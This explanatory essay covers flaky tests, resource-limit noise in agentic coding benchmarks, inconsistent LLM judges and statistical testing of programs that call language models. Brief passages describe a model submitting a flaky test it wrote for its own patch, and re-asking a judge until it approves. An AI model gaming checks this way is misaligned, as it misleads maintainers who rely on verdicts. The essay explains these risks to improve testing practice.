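Developers usually rerun a flaky test when it fails, which takes a lot of computing time on large projects. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, cite a report that SAP, a business software company, uses 500 hours of computing time a day to handle flaky failures through reruns. That figure covers only the checks run before changes go into the main version of its HANA database.

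Rerunning tests can also hide real faults. Suppose a patch introduces a race condition that makes a test fail in 30% of runs, and the harness accepts the patch if any of three attempts passes. All three attempts will fail only 2.7% of the time, so the harness will accept the patch 97.3% of the time. Users will still encounter the fault in 30% of runs if their conditions resemble the test's. Even a fault that appeared in 90% of runs would get through about 27% of the time.

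The harness could instead require every run to pass. With ten runs, it would accept the patch whose fault appears in 30% of runs less than 3% of the time. But this rule wouldn't work for the project with 1,000 slightly flaky tests, because even a perfect patch would almost never get through ten runs without a false failure.

A more useful approach is to rerun the failing test many times on both the old and patched versions and compare the failure rates. If the test fails in 30 of 100 runs with the patch and in none without it, the patch probably contributes to the failures. If it fails equally often on both versions, the patch probably isn't responsible, but the program may have an older bug that needs fixing. Either way, the harness should record the failed runs, since reporting only a "pass" after two failures hides evidence that the test fails intermittently.

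Someone then has to find the cause, which often isn't clear from the test's code. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 flaky tests of whole programs, each of which had both passed and failed on the same version. Using the test code and the log together, they could identify a cause for only 42% of the tests. To explain the rest, they would have needed more information about what happened during the run.

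### Flaky tests that models write

Models now write many tests, and some are flaky. Berndt and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a Mistral model to add tests to four database systems, and found 115 flaky tests after 30 runs of each compiling test. For two of the databases, DuckDB and SQLite, none of the existing tests was flaky in 30 runs, but 99 of the models' tests were, or about 0.03% of the new tests that passed. For SAP HANA, about 0.3% of the models' passing tests were flaky, compared with 0.07% of the existing ones. For MySQL, the models' tests were no more likely to be flaky overall than the developers' tests.

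In 72 of the 115 cases, the test relied on the database returning rows in a particular order without specifying a sort order. Another test generated 10,000 random numbers and required a measure of their spread to be exactly 250. A model could write a test like this for its own patch and submit both after the test passes, but the test might later fail on someone else's correct patch.

Models also copy flakiness from the tests they are given. Berndt and colleagues added a check that failed at random half the time to existing tests, then had the models write more tests. The check appeared in about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the examples for SAP HANA because its source code is private and wasn't in the models' training data.

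Running a test 30 times reliably exposes flakiness only if the test fails fairly often. A test that fails 15% of the time has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs, but one that fails 1% of the time has only a 26% chance. Gültekin and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times and still missed some flaky tests.

### The size of the machine

A harness usually limits how much memory, processing power and time a program can use. If a correct patch needs slightly more than the limit, it may pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one.

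In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system had been enforcing those figures as strict limits, stopping any container that went over them even for a moment. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six allowances, from the strict limits to no limits.

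| Resources | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| The stated amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the stated amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented most of the infrastructure errors but barely affected the success rate, because most of the agents that had run out of memory would have given a wrong answer anyway. Increasing the resources further let agents succeed with approaches that had been impossible before. In one task that involved fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing several large data-science libraries. With tight limits, the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any code. Other AI models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

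Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each. Five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under three points on such benchmarks unless the systems ran with the same resources.

The agent started afresh on every attempt in these experiments, so the six points include differences in what the agents wrote as well as in how the harness handled it. There is also some evidence from solutions that stay the same between runs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, on a later version of the benchmark, lists eight tasks where the limits had been too tight for even the reference solutions to finish consistently. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits and gave agents eight hours per task.

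Ding and colleagues took 1,929 old SWE-bench verdicts from an experiment with a self-improving coding agent. They ran the tests on each unchanged patch six more times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of one processor. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts contradicted the old one. Seven of those disagreements disappeared when the researchers moved to another machine. Rebuilding the containers changed the majority verdict for 16 patches.

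These disagreements did not change which version of the agent came out best, because the winner had led by 13 tasks out of 200. But a wrong verdict matters just as much to someone checking a single patch, even if the other 99% of verdicts are right.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A model that judges patches can vary in its verdicts for the same reasons that a model that writes them can vary in its output, even at temperature zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict on which model won, or whether they tied, changed on 21.2% of the questions.

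The overall score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A maintainer checking one patch gets only one verdict, so no other verdict can offset a change in it. The changes were concentrated among close comparisons. The outcome changed 43% of the time when an earlier run had ended in a tie, compared with about 5% when the judge had a strong preference.

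Judges differ greatly in how often this happens. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on similar comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts, but about 40% on the questions where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing how often its verdicts flip.

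A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, the outcome changed on only 5.6% of questions, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models that each scored the same answers three times. The model that gave identical scores 97.3% of the time was further from people's scores than the model that did so 92.3% of the time.

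Small changes to the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two pieces of code and added irrelevant cues to the prompt. One of these cues lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the tests were the same.

A majority vote helps only if the judge is usually right about the patch in question. Suppose a judge accepts a particular wrong patch 40% of the time. The majority of five independent reviews would accept it 32% of the time. If the judge accepted it 60% of the time, the majority would accept it 68% of the time. The worst approach is to keep asking until the judge approves. With up to five reviews, a judge with the 40% acceptance rate would approve the patch at least once 92% of the time.

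### When the program itself calls a model

Suppose an online shop has a program that sorts customers' emails. It sends each email to a language model, which returns a category ("refund", "delivery" or "other") and a one-sentence summary. Someone reports that the program files refund requests under "delivery" if they mention a parcel. In its patch, an agent rewrites the instructions the program sends to the model.

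A test can't require one exact summary, because many different summaries would be acceptable. It can require the category "refund" for a particular email, but the patched program may get that right only 19 times out of 20. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such programs as "distributional rather than point-valued", so testers have to judge a range of outputs and how often each occurs. They can do this in several ways, but each lacks something that an exact assertion or a proof would provide.

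**Properties that every output must have.** The test can check that the category is one of the three permitted words, that the summary is under 200 characters and that any order number in it also appears in the email. These checks take little effort and work on any email, even when nobody has written down the right answer. But a program that put every email in "other" would pass them, just as the function that returned an empty list met the incomplete sorting contract. A test that asserts the exact category of a known refund request would catch this error.

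Passing a property check on 1,000 emails also doesn't prove that the next output will pass. Developers can make some properties provable by putting ordinary code around the model. If that code replaces any unknown category with "other", a verifier can prove that the program always returns a permitted category, but not that the category is right.

**Relations between outputs.** Changing the customer's name in the email shouldn't change its category, and neither should adding "Have a nice day" at the end. These are metamorphic relations, like the one for Django's usernames. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys their use with language models, where testers often have no exact output to compare against. But the relation still holds if the program wrongly files the email under "delivery" with both names.

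Randomness can also break a relation that the program generally respects. If the program picks the right category 95% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, two independent runs will disagree 9.5% of the time even if the name has no effect. So the tester has to check whether changing the name causes more disagreement than running the same email twice.

The harness can save the model's reply to an email and return the saved text whenever the test runs. The test then incurs no model fees, and it can use exact assertions because the rest of the program behaves like ordinary software. Recordings can also test how the program handles failures. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some model hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, or refused requests because too many had arrived. A developer can save one of each and replay it in a test.

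But a recorded reply can't show whether the shop's patch works, because the patch changes the instructions and the saved reply was a response to the old ones. A strict harness will find no matching recording and stop, much as an old log can fail to match a patched program. A lenient harness will return the old reply, so the test will give the same result whether the new instructions are good or bad.

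**Pass rates.** To find out whether the new instructions help, the team has to send real emails to the real model and count the right answers. If the program sorts *n* emails and gets a share *p* right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Suppose the old program sorts 85 of 100 emails correctly and the patched one sorts 92. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78–92% and 87–97%, and the improvement could well be luck. With 850 and 920 out of 1,000, the intervals narrow to about 83–87% and 90–94%, and the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

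This formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. Ding and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit instead. In one of their experiments, none of the 59 Go patches lost its passing verdict when they blocked the network. If the patches were independent, the true rate of lost verdicts could still be as high as 4.95%, since at that rate all 59 would keep their verdicts about 5% of the time. To bring the limit below 3%, they would have needed 99 patches with no lost verdicts.

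The patches may not have been independent, because they came from only 25 tasks. If Ding and colleagues count tasks instead of patches, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a lost verdict is 11.3%. Similarly, if the shop ran ten emails 100 times each, it would learn how reliably the program handles those ten, but little about the thousands of other emails customers send.

A pass rate also needs a pass mark, and a program whose true success rate is close to the mark can get different verdicts on different runs. If the team requires at least 90 correct answers out of 100, a program with a true success rate of 90% will pass about 58% of the time. The figure is about 10% for a program with a true rate of 85%, and about 99% for one with a true rate of 95%. An exact assertion on ordinary, repeatable code gives the same verdict on every run, so a single failure is enough to show that something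 is wrong.

The average can hide a fault that affects only some users. If few of the test emails are in Spanish, the patched program's overall pass rate could rise from 85% to 92% even though it files every Spanish refund request under "other". To notice this, the team would have to include enough Spanish emails and report their pass rate separately.
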